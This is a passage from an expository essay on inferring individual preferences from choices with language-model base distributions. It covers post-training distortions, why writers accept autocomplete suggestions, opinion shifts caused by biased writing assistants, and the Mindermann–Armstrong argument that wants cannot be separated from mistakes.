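| Disliked phrase | −3.18 | 1.42 | 0 | −0.74 |

When the base model represents the average person, the inferred weight on a reader's wish not to be insulted is zero, because nearly everyone shares that wish and the base model already includes it. The zero means the reader minds insults as much as other people do, but it is easy to misread as indifference.

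The vegetarian's score of −4.33 compares them with the general population. Compared with vegetarians who order meat at one meal in a hundred, the same person would score +1.65 and appear to like meat. Both comparisons are correct, but neither measures how much the person wants meat. If the general population began ordering meat as rarely as those vegetarians, the person's score would rise from −4.33 to +1.65 without any change in what they eat or want.

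The average-person base gives the disliked phrase a score with the wrong sign, because this writer's habits differ from other people's, so n isn't the same for everyone and the difference ends up in d. The chance base gives a negative score, but it would do the same for any phrase that appears in fewer than half of all paragraphs, including the writer's favourites. Using the writer's own past as the base is more informative if the writer sets out to break the habit. If the rate then falls from 4% to 2%, the score is −0.71.

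### Could anyone observe a person without desires?

Of the four bases, only the desire-free one measures everything a person wants, but we made up its numbers in these cases. Someone with no desires wouldn't order dinner or write a story, so we have nobody to observe. Habits also come partly from earlier desires. A vegetarian of twenty years may skip the meat section of the menu without thinking, and it is unclear whether removing their desires should remove that habit too. We could calculate n(x) by rescaling q(x) exp(−v(x)), but only if we already knew v.

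Removing one desire at a time is more realistic than removing them all. A researcher could pay people the same amount whatever they choose, or ask a writer to continue a stranger's story. Other desires, such as the desire to finish quickly, would probably then drive the choices, so the result would be a base model for measuring the removed desire, with the others still in it.

Researchers can at least examine an AI model at an earlier stage of training, but the model may already have values at that stage. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and inferred how much weight each model put on being informative, being kind and how the speaker comes across. They trained two starting models on two sets of feedback, using two methods. The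 choice of starting model had a lasting effect, apparently larger than the effect of the feedback or the method. However, both starting models had already learned to follow instructions, so their values may not have come from text prediction alone.

### How well language models predict individuals

In practice, a language model is closest to the average-person base. Its accuracy can be misleading here, because a model that captures only v can still predict individuals well. If 70% of people answer yes to a question, always predicting yes is right 70% of the time.

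A "digital twin" is a language model that answers questions as a particular person, based on that person's earlier answers. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins built from more than 500 answers per person reach 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of the rate at which people reproduce their own answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) measures, for each question, the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the humans' answers. Knowing v doesn't raise this correlation, because v is the same for everyone. The correlation was modest, comparable to that between height and intelligence, and was 0.145 for models that had only demographic facts about each person.

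In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. On openness, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.50 with the posts and 0.58 without them. For the least open quarter of people, it was off by about 1.1 even with the posts. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better with unusual people.

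*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a much larger dataset, transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Adding facts such as a participant's age, education and questionnaire answers changed the models' predictions of that participant by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. This is convenient for anyone who wants the base model to represent an average person, because most of d is then left to estimate from the person's choices.

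The average over people differs from the average taste. Suppose half of all writers use plot turns 1% of the time and the other half 19%. The pooled base probability is then 10%. A writer midway between the two groups in log-odds would use plot turns 4.6% of the time, and relative to the pooled base, plot turns would have a desirability of −0.83 for that writer. For a writer who used them 10% of the time, their desirability would be zero, although no one else in the population writes that way.

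### A chatbot as the base

Developers turn a plain text predictor into a chatbot through further training, called post-training. The KL-penalised kind that Korbak and colleagues analyse ideally tilts the plain model by r/β, where the reward r usually comes from human raters. If this chatbot serves as the base model, the fitted term is d − r/β instead of d, which subtracts the raters' preferences from the person's.

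Suppose the plain model's odds of a plot turn against description are 1:6, and raters' preference for calm prose lowers them to 1:48 in the chatbot. Measured against the chatbot, an ordinary writer who follows the 1:6 odds appears to prefer plot turns by 2.08, the same score the story writer gets against the plain model. The story writer's score doubles to 4.16.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard training on pooled comparisons ranks each answer by how often it beats the others, averaged over raters. This voting rule, called the Borda count, ignores how much each rater cares. In their example, a chatbot for college applicants learns to say less about a grant for poor students because most of the users who rate its answers are well off.

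Post-training can also concentrate nearly all the probability on one answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, it always gave A. For some target distributions, the log-probabilities of the top two answers were more than 14 nats apart. If the base model favored A by 14 nats, a person who picks B 30% of the time would appear to prefer B to A by about 13 nats.

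In the open model OLMo 2, the average distance between requested and actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 at the end. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) discusses typicality bias, raters' tendency to favour familiar text, which may be one cause of such narrowing of the output distribution. If reward rises with ln q(x), where q(x) is the base model's probability of text x, training raises q(x) to a power above one. Estimating the coefficient on ln q(x), instead of fixing it at one, would correct for that power but not for raters' tastes in content.

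Jang and colleagues also got round the problem by asking the model to state the probabilities in a single answer, which reduced the average distance from the target from 0.52 to 0.03. For a short list of options, an analyst could therefore ask a chatbot for the base probabilities instead of reading them from its output. This wouldn't work for whole texts, which are too numerous to list.

Plain models are often a better base than post-trained ones, but not always. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison, and that the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared plain models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in games with repeated rounds, such as bargaining.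 The plain model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained one in 22. But the post-trained models predicted better in one-shot games, by 57 comparisons to 14, and in choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves a model's predictions towards behaviour that people approve of, which makes the predictions more accurate where people behave that way. But in repeated games, people also bluff and retaliate. If the base model is a chatbot, ordinary retaliation could look like one player's unusual desire for revenge.

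Plain models also do poorly in some settings that their training text rarely covers. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured models' perplexity on messages people send to ChatGPT. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens (words or word fragments) that would leave a model equally uncertain. It was 98 for a plain Llama 3 model and 26 for its chatbot version. Training the plain model on other users' messages lowered it to 5.6, and starting that training from the chatbot gave worse results. The best average-person base may therefore be a plain model with extra training on the right population in the right setting.

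### Prediction errors read as desires

The drop in perplexity from 98 to 5.6 is about 2.9 nats per token. The test users were different from the training users, so none of that gain came from knowing the individual. An analyst who used the untrained model as the base for one user's messages could mistake those 2.9 nats for that user's personal tastes, when they mostly reflect how people write to chatbots. For comparison, the story writer's entire departure from the base model was 0.35 nats per choice.

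Suppose the story writer's base model has learned mainly from novels, and someone uses it to analyse screenplays. It assigns description a probability of 0.6 and dialogue 0.3, but the correct probabilities for screenplays are 0.2 and 0.7. An ordinary screenwriter then appears to prefer dialogue to description by 1.95.

Other people's choices in the same setting can expose this error. If q is the average of everyone's choice probabilities, the ratio P(x)/q(x), averaged over people, must equal one for every option. For dialogue in screenplays, the average ratio would instead be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Multiplying each base probability by its average ratio corrects the base for that setting. This correction needs records from many people. It also removes any wish they all share from the inferred preferences, as an average-person base is supposed to do.

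*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when actions vary continuously, a small error in the assumed model of a person's behaviour can make the inferred reward badly wrong. The example it constructs is contrived, because the person's behaviour is changed at exactly the actions in the record. Under milder conditions, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the real and assumed behaviour, where c measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves.

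In the reweighting model with a single plot-turn feature, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted share of plot turns. For weights that keep p between 10% and 90%, the curvature is at least 0.09, so c = 0.09. Suppose the correct base probability of a plot turn is 0.2, the analyst uses 0.1, and the writer uses plot turns 40% of the time. At the true weight, the divergence is 0.073 nats, so the bound on the error in the estimated weight is 1.27. The actual error is 0.81.

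The guarantee is much weaker for rare options, where p(1 − p) is tiny. If the base model gives an option a probability of 0.1% instead of the correct 0.2%, the prediction error is tiny, but it still adds 0.69 to the option's inferred desirability. Errors about which options were available can be worse. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that an observer with the wrong list of options may mistake a person's choice for the worst possible one and infer the opposite of what the person wants.

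### When the difference is enough

There is a good argument that a tool needs only d for personalisation. If it generates text from the same average-person base that it used to estimate d, its output distribution is proportional to q(x) exp(d(x)). Since q already contains v, this is equivalent to n(x) exp(v(x) + d(x)), rescaled. For example, a meal-planning tool has to learn that a customer avoids meat, but not that they like fresh food, because the base model's suggestions already reflect that preference.

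Some personalisation methods build on this idea. *Measuring What Makes You Unique* (2025) proposes describing users to a language model by how they differ from other users. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turns a user's review of a product into a list of numbers and subtracts the numbers for other people's reviews of the same product. This makes the base the average reviewer of that product instead of the average person.

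Qiu and colleagues also tested the earlier method, which compares users in words. When a model with seven billion parameters wrote book reviews, their similarity to the user's real review was 0.174 with no personal information, 0.238 with a summary of the user's history, and 0.246 with the comparison in words. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the user's history at all. They report that the numerical version did better still, but it also keeps the user's own numbers alongside the differences for context.

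The argument fails if the tool applies d to a different base or exaggerates d. Suppose a reader enjoys wit, and a witty insult scores 2 points higher than a courteous reply under d. In the average-person base, the odds of the insult are 1 to 999. Adding d raises them to about 1 to 135, so insults remain rare. If the tool multiplies d by five to please the reader more, the odds become 22 to 1 in favour of the insult. With the desire-free odds of 1 to 9 from the test case, the insult would score 2.71 points lower than the courteous reply under v + d, and multiplying v + d by five would make insults rarer still.

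## Why people accept suggestions they do not prefer

Every acceptance rule so far has assumed that only a suggestion's desirability and some noise determine whether a person accepts it. Studies of writing and coding tools have found other causes of acceptance. Leaving these out of the model distorts the fitted desirabilities, just as an error in the base model does.

### The reasons writers give

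In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short piece on whether social media is good for society. Whenever participants paused while writing, an AI assistant that the researchers had set to argue for one side suggested how to continue. Each participant then watched a replay of the session and explained what they had been thinking.

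Participants gave four main reasons for accepting suggestions: they agreed with the content, they admired the prose, accepting was easier than composing, or they saw the suggestion as a draft they could change. The agreement was often weak. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". In the logistic rule, these writers have a low threshold t, so an accept shows only that a suggestion was good enough. The competition rule assumes it was better than what they would have written.

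After about four sentences, two participants also trusted the assistant so much that they began pressing tab to accept suggestions they hadn't fully read.

We can extend the logistic rule to include some of these causes. The overall chance of accepting suggestion x becomes

a(x) = r + (1 − r) σ(b(u(x) + Δ(x)) + k m(x) − t)

where σ is the logistic function, r is the share of suggestions that the person accepts unread, m(x) is the number of seconds that accepting saves, k is how much each second counts, and Δ(x) is how far the person's desire for x has drifted since the record began. If r, k and Δ are all zero, this is the original rule. An ordinary log reveals only a(x), so estimating the other terms takes extra data.

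### Saved effort

Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, score suggestions by the time they save. The score for an accepted suggestion is the time needed to write it, minus the time needed to read it and a fixed time for moving the eyes. An ignored suggestion saves no writing time, but the reading and eye-movement times are still subtracted. Their initial estimates, for a handwriting device, were 521 milliseconds to write a character, 40 to read one and 60 for the eye movement, so accepting a 50-character suggestion would save about 24 seconds.

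To measure how much suggestions slow typing, nine people typed 42 set sentences with and without them. A suggestion delayed the next keypress by about 9 milliseconds if it matched what the person was typing and about 50 if it didn't, and longer suggestions caused no more delay. With delays this short, a tool designed only for speed should always show its best guess. Chitnis and colleagues point out that real users don't like this, so people must care about more than speed.

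When people choose their own words, accepting suggestions may save them much less time than the amount of accepted text would lead one to expect. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 logged sessions from an earlier experiment on the same question. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. They spent at least 37 of those seconds evaluating suggestions. Several of the people interviewed said that judging a finished sentence was easier than thinking of one, so suggestions may mostly save mental effort.

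Other tools save more time. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people in India and the US write four short texts each. 65 of the people received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which cut the average writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. These suggestions came from a newer model than those in the sessions Bhat and colleagues studied, and appeared after a much shorter pause. An estimate of m(x) for one tool therefore can't safely be used for another.

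People sometimes choose AI text even when it saves them no effort. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write a paragraph on each of three political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version, which the writers could edit, and they chose between the two. Although they had already written their own paragraphs, they preferred the AI version 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

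A tool could estimate k by randomly varying the effort of accepting a suggestion while keeping its text the same. Suppose the tool sometimes requires the story writer to accept word by word, which takes ten seconds longer and lowers the log-odds of acceptance by 0.5, or 0.05 per second. If a ready-made plot turn saves 20 seconds more than a ready-made description, effort accounts for 1.0 of the plot turn's 3.58 lead under the logistic rule, leaving 2.58.

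This calculation treats a second of pressing keys as equal to a second of working out what should happen next, which may be far more tiring. Varying the keypresses doesn't vary that mental effort. If accepting a plot turn always spares the writer the same amount of thinking, the log can be used to estimate only the sum of that saving and the writer's desire for plot turns.

### Accepting without reading

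*Reading Between the Lines* (2022) counted 61 periods in which programmers using GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding tool, accepted a suggestion and put off thinking about it until afterwards. Some wanted to see the code with its usual colour highlighting, and others wanted to see what Copilot would suggest next. These suggestions averaged 76 characters, compared with 69 for suggestions that the programmers had checked first. The difference was well within chance, so a suggestion's length doesn't show whether the programmer checked it before accepting it.

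Suppose the story writer sees 100 pieces of dialogue, accepts 30 without reading them, and reads the other 70, accepting 14. The logged acceptance rate is 44%, more than twice the 20% rate for the dialogue they read. We can recover the 20% by subtracting the share accepted unread from the logged rate and dividing by the share read: (0.44 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.20.

The table applies the same 30% to all three kinds of continuation, using the writer's usual acceptance rates for the suggestions they read.

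| Continuation | Accepted when read | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 10% | 37% |
| Dialogue | 20% | 44% |
| Plot turn | 80% | 86% |
| Plot turn minus description, exponential rule | 2.08 | 0.84 |
| Plot turn minus description, logistic rule | 3.58 | 2.35 |

The order of the three kinds stays the same, but the differences shrink, and a writer with strong tastes appears to have mild ones.

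The log alone gives only an upper limit for r, the share of suggestions the writer accepts unread. That limit is 37%, the acceptance rate for description, and any lower value fits the log. Under the exponential rule, the plot turn's lead over description is 0.84 if r is zero, 2.08 if it is 30% and 3.24 if it is 35%, so a small error in r can greatly change the estimated lead.

People also reject suggestions unread. Participants in the study by Agarwal and colleagues saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 12.3% of them. They made 68.8% of their rejections within half a second of the suggestion appearing, perhaps before they had fully considered it. If we leave out those rejections and assume that the writers considered everything they accepted, the acceptance rate rises to 31%.

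Rejecting suggestions without reading them distorts the estimates less than accepting them without reading them. If the story writer ignores half of all suggestions, the acceptance rates fall to 5%, 10% and 40%. The ratios between them don't change, so the exponential rule still puts a plot turn 2.08 above description, but the logistic rule's estimate falls from 3.58 to 2.54. If the writer ignores one kind of suggestion more than another, both estimates will be wrong.

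### Measuring attention

One way to estimate r is to plant suggestions that anyone who read them would reject. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Tab or Not to Tab* with 55 students on a first-year programming course. Their tool suggested one line of code at a time and occasionally offered a deliberately wrong one, such as a line that counted down when the program needed to count up. If attentive people always reject such lines, the share of planted lines that someone accepts estimates r. A writer who accepts 30% of planted suggestions and 44% of ordinary ones would, by the same calculation as before, be accepting 20% of the suggestions they read.

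Students who accepted more suggestions with the tab key also accepted more of the planted errors (rank correlation 0.73). Part of this correlation is automatic, because someone who accepts nearly everything will accept the errors too, and accepted errors count towards the overall acceptance rate. A beginner may also read a wrong line carefully and believe it is correct, in which case the share of accepted errors overstates r.

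For fiction, the tool might suggest dialogue for a character who died in the previous chapter. These checks would have to be rare, or the writer would learn to look for them and read everything else more carefully too.

Reading time is easier to collect but harder to interpret. In the same study, students who waited longer before responding accepted somewhat fewer of the errors, but the correlation was only −0.26, which is about borderline statistically significant for a group this small. The average wait was 12.2 seconds, far longer than it takes to read one line of code, so it must include time spent thinking about the program or looking elsewhere. A very quick accept is also ambiguous, because the writer may not have read the suggestion or may have recognised the exact words they were about to type.

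### Habits of accepting

Some people accept far more suggestions than others, whatever the tool offers. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied about 66,000 suggestions made to 113 developers at a large technology company. They trained a small neural network to predict each decision from 12 features, none of which described the suggestion itself. The features included how often the developer had recently accepted suggestions, the average time between suggestions, and the version of the code editor. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the network predicted 92% of the decisions correctly.

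Its accuracy fell to 85% without the features describing the developer's habits, and to 83% without the editor version. Accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions of the editor. The company's explanation is that the AI model had been trained on older code and its suggestions became less useful as the software around it changed. Accepted suggestions also tended to go to developers who received suggestions less often, perhaps because frequent suggestions break people's concentration.

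Content may still matter despite these results. Jiang and colleagues also tested the length of each suggestion and its similarity to the preceding code, and neither clearly distinguished accepted suggestions from rejected ones. But these are crude measures, and the log doesn't record whether a suggestion matched what the developer intended to write. A developer with a high acceptance rate may accept suggestions out of habit, or may do work that the tool handles well.

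In the model, a general readiness to accept suggestions lowers a person's threshold t. This threshold cancels when we compare two options for the same person, but it can cause errors when we pool records from different people. Suppose two writers have no preference between plot turns and description. One accepts 60% of everything and sees 80 plot turns and 20 descriptions. The other accepts 10% of everything and sees 20 plot turns and 80 descriptions. Together they accept 50 of the 100 plot turns and 20 of the 100 descriptions, so plot turns appear 1.39 more desirable. Fitting a separate threshold for each writer reduces the difference to zero.

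The same correction would help when acceptance rates change over time. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, writers accepted 9.2% of suggestions in the first third of a task and 15.9% in the last third. The suggestions may have improved as the model saw more of the text, or the writers may have become more willing to accept them. If the tool offers more plot turns near the end of a story, fitting a single threshold will make the general rise in acceptance look like a preference for plot turns.

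### What happens after an accept

People who accept a suggestion may not intend to keep it. In the study by Hutchison and colleagues, students used the tab key to accept an average of 17.1 suggestions that they kept, 17.7 that they immediately edited, and 0.6 that they immediately deleted. A log of only the tab key would therefore count about twice as many accepted suggestions as the students left unchanged.

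Someone who accepts a draft in order to edit it is weighing the text they expect to end up with against the effort of getting there. If the story writer accepts a murder and immediately changes it to a kidnapping, accepting the suggestion is mainly evidence of their preference for the kidnapping, so an analyst should score the final text. But the writer might never have thought of a crime without the suggestion. In the interviews by Bhat and colleagues, writers often changed a suggestion's wording but kept its main idea.

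Later deletions can help correct for inattention. Of the 100 pieces of dialogue, the writer accepted 30 unread and 14 after reading. If they later reread the 30 and keep only the 20% they would have accepted at first, six remain. The final text then contains 20 of the 100 suggestions, which is the correct rate, and finding it requires no estimate of r. If they reread only half of the 30, they keep three and leave the other 15 in the text unexamined, for a total of 32. The share that survives is a better measure than the share accepted, but it is too high if the writer never checks some of the suggestions they accepted unread. It may also be too low, because writers sometimes delete text they liked when the story changes direction.

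Writers can leave a suggestion unedited without liking everything about it. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly. Readers who didn't know about the AI rated the writers' views as more extreme when the writers used it, by an average of 4.5 points out of 100. The writers didn't want this, and on average rated the acceptability of AI making their views seem more extreme at 35 out of 100. In a follow-up study with 669 writers, warnings about such effects didn't reliably change how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it.

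In another study, Röttger and colleagues had the AI write several versions of each paragraph and automatically selected the one predicted to distort the writer's position least. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The milder paragraphs also made the writers seem less clear and less confident, and writers value both qualities. An analyst whose model had extremity as its only feature would miss this and conclude from the drop of 0.41 in the log-odds of preferring the AI's text that people want to sound extreme.

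To separate a desire for clarity from a desire for extremity, the tool would have to vary the two qualities independently. Randomly choosing between two versions isn't enough if one is always both clearer and more extreme. Readers tended to see the two qualities together (correlation 0.52), so it may be hard to produce every combination.

### When suggestions change what people want

An assistant can also change the writer's desires, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to write a paragraph supporting that side, and were also more likely to say they held that opinion. The 1,291 sessions that Bhat and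 colleagues analysed come from this experiment, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

Newer experiments have found the same effect on other topics. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. After writing with a biased assistant, people expressed views closer to its position. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

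Merely reading AI-written text can also shift people's views. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results, some of which included an AI-generated summary. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its position than people who saw none. A writer's desires might therefore shift because of suggestions they reject or never respond to.

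Suppose the desirability of a plot turn to the story writer starts 2.08 above that of description and rises by 0.2 for every hundred plot turns the tool shows. After 500 plot turns, the difference is 3.08. A single fit to the whole record would give roughly 2.58, which matches the writer's preferences only around the midpoint of the record. If the tool responds to the fitted desirabilities by showing more plot turns, it will speed up the drift it is measuring. Fitting each month separately would show the change but not its cause.

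A suggestion can also bring a topic to mind without making it more desirable. Bhat and colleagues found that people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing about that topic in their own words. Some of this association may arise because the assistant bases its suggestions on what the person has already written. But the groups with opposing assistants wrote about different topics, which is consistent with the suggestions influencing them. Some interviewees wrote about a topic to argue against a suggestion they had rejected. The model represents this as a rise in the topic's base probability q(x), not in its desirability, but an observer can't distinguish the two from the writer's choices.

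Changes in style are similarly hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues found that Indian and American essays became more alike when both groups used the assistant. A classifier trained to identify a writer's country from an email asking for leave was 83% accurate on emails written without AI and 60% accurate on those written with it. The Indian essays moved towards the Americans' unaided style more than the reverse. But the Indian participants took about 53% of their text from the assistant and the Americans about 42%, so the essays could have converged without any change in taste. The participants didn't write unaided afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether they had adopted the new style as their own.

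People can also defer to an AI at the moment of choice, and this is easier to measure. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They switched in about 33% of cases when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. A writing tool could occasionally take a similar measurement by asking what the writer plans to do next before it shows a suggestion. Comparing the plan with the final text would show how often suggestions change the writer's mind, although stating a plan might make the writer more likely to stick to it.

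A company could measure lasting drift by randomly giving some users a tool that suggests more plot turns, then switching off suggestions for everyone and comparing what the two groups write. The difference would be the average lasting effect of the extra suggestions, including any change in what comes to mind. It wouldn't show how much a particular writer had drifted, because nobody can observe what that writer would have wanted without the tool. Switching the extra suggestions on and off for one person doesn't solve this, because any lasting effect carries over into the periods when they are off.

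## From fitted desirability to true preferences

Suppose an analyst has fitted the story writer's record with great care and puts a plot turn 2.08 above description. To conclude that the writer truly wants plot turns that much more, the analyst needs four premises:

1. The writer's choices follow the reweighting formula.
2. The base model captures everything that affects those choices except what this writer wants.
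3. The tilt that remains comes from the writer's wants and not from mistakes.
4. The wants that drive the writer's choices are the ones that count.

People follow the formula only approximately, as decoy effects show, but a better formula could reduce that error. Base models contain other people's tastes and miss some of the writer's habits, so the fitted term at best measures how this writer differs from others. Even if researchers solved both problems, the analyst would still have to separate wants from mistakes and decide which wants matter. More data would help much less with either task.

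### Wants and mistakes

The formula already allows for random mistakes, which average out over many choices, but systematic mistakes remain. If the writer always underestimates how hard a plot turn will be to resolve later, part of the tilt towards plot turns comes from that error, but the fit includes it in the writer's preferences. A tool can measure careless acceptance by inserting bad suggestions on purpose, but most mistakes have no such test.

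Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), prove that behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. A pair fits if applying its planner to its reward function produces exactly what the person does. They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add no information.

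Take a writer who always picks a plot turn over description. All of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for a plot turn | Reward for description |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: takes a plot turn whatever the rewards | Any value | Any value |

The proof uses only the indifferent planner, which produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. The writer's behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function.

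The reweighting formula has the same problem. Since b and u appear only as a product, a precision b of 1 with u 2.08 higher for plot turns than for description gives the same probabilities as a precision of −1 with u 2.08 lower. In the indifferent reading, u is zero everywhere and the base model equals the writer's own shares. Analysts exclude the anti-rational reading by requiring b to be positive, a sensible convention that nothing in the writer's choices supports.

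Watching the writer in new environments can separate liking a thing from liking what it leads to, but it can't distinguish someone who always maximises R from someone who always minimises −R, because the two behave identically in every environment.

An AI that acted on the wrong reward function could do a lot of harm. Mindermann and Armstrong measure this harm by regret, the gap between the reward an AI achieves for the person and the most it could have achieved. Suppose an AI has to choose one of two endings for a story, each worth between −1 and 1 to the writer. If the AI picks an ending worth −1 when the other was worth 1, the regret is 2, the largest possible. Choosing by coin toss lowers the worst case to 1, and no strategy can lower it further. In general, whatever the AI does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half of the worst possible.

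### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this principle, Occam's razor, doesn't identify the right pair. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A program that describes a fitting pair can also produce the person's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pairs in the table are almost that simple, because a few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into an indifferent planner, or into a reward function that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function also hardly lengthens the program, so a person's real preferences and their exact opposite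 are about equally simple.

The pair that most of us would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the ones in the table, because it has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include this effect as a mistake, with its size for each person and product.

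Mindermann and Armstrong offer this last step as a conjecture, with arguments but no proof. Their results depend on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right pair is the single character 0. But in any ordinary language, a reward function and its negative are so nearly equal in complexity that simplicity can't reliably identify the right one, whether or not the conjecture is true.

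People's wants are still knowable. We judge what other people want all the time, and our judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't come from observation alone. When Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, it would have been absurd to suggest that he was trying to lose and failed. But a parent who beats a small child at chess may have been trying to lose. We tell the two cases apart using what we know about prize money and parents, and we might not be able to do so from the moves alone.

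### Keeping the good parts of a decision

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and asked for any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical difficulty, but thought researchers had made very little progress on it.

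A system that only predicts a person can do no better than imitate them. To do better, it needs a model of the person's mistakes, which is its only source of information about which parts of their decisions to keep and which to correct. More accurate predictions don't provide this information, since a perfect prediction reproduces the good and bad parts alike. Christiano doubted that describing how people depart from rational pursuit of their goals would be any easier than describing all of human behaviour. A simple model of error can be good enough for a narrow task like driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

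The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could reach 100%, but a small error in how it represents the plan could bring it below 99%. An analyst who chose the more accurate model would then get the person's goal wrong.

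### Building mistakes into the model

One reply is to model known biases explicitly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which values a reward d days away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, $100 today is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth $55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth $3.23 and $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger one, but changes their mind on day 30 and takes the $100.

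In their main example, a simulated person walks through a small town to find lunch. The direct route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. On three trips, the person ends up at a doughnut shop twice and reaches the café once, by a longer route that avoids the temptation. Counting the choices suggests that the person prefers doughnuts. A model without temptation gives the same result and can only treat the café trip as noise. The model that includes temptation gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because temptation explains the detour.

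Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The model and the people were therefore both close to undecided. Their agreement also supports the model only indirectly, because it compares the model with human judgement, not with anyone's known preferences.

Actions like the detour could be useful evidence in other records. For example, a writer who turns off autocomplete before starting an important chapter may be avoiding suggestions they expect to accept and later regret.

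Leaving out a bias can lead a model to assign high probability to the wrong preferences. Steinhardt and Evans consider Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last one. If she were fully rational, she would write it on the first day or never. After six days, a model that allows only random mistakes assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, while one that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns this a high probability. But the modeler has to think of each bias in advance. A model that leaves out forgetting may infer that a person who keeps losing a password intends to keep resetting it.

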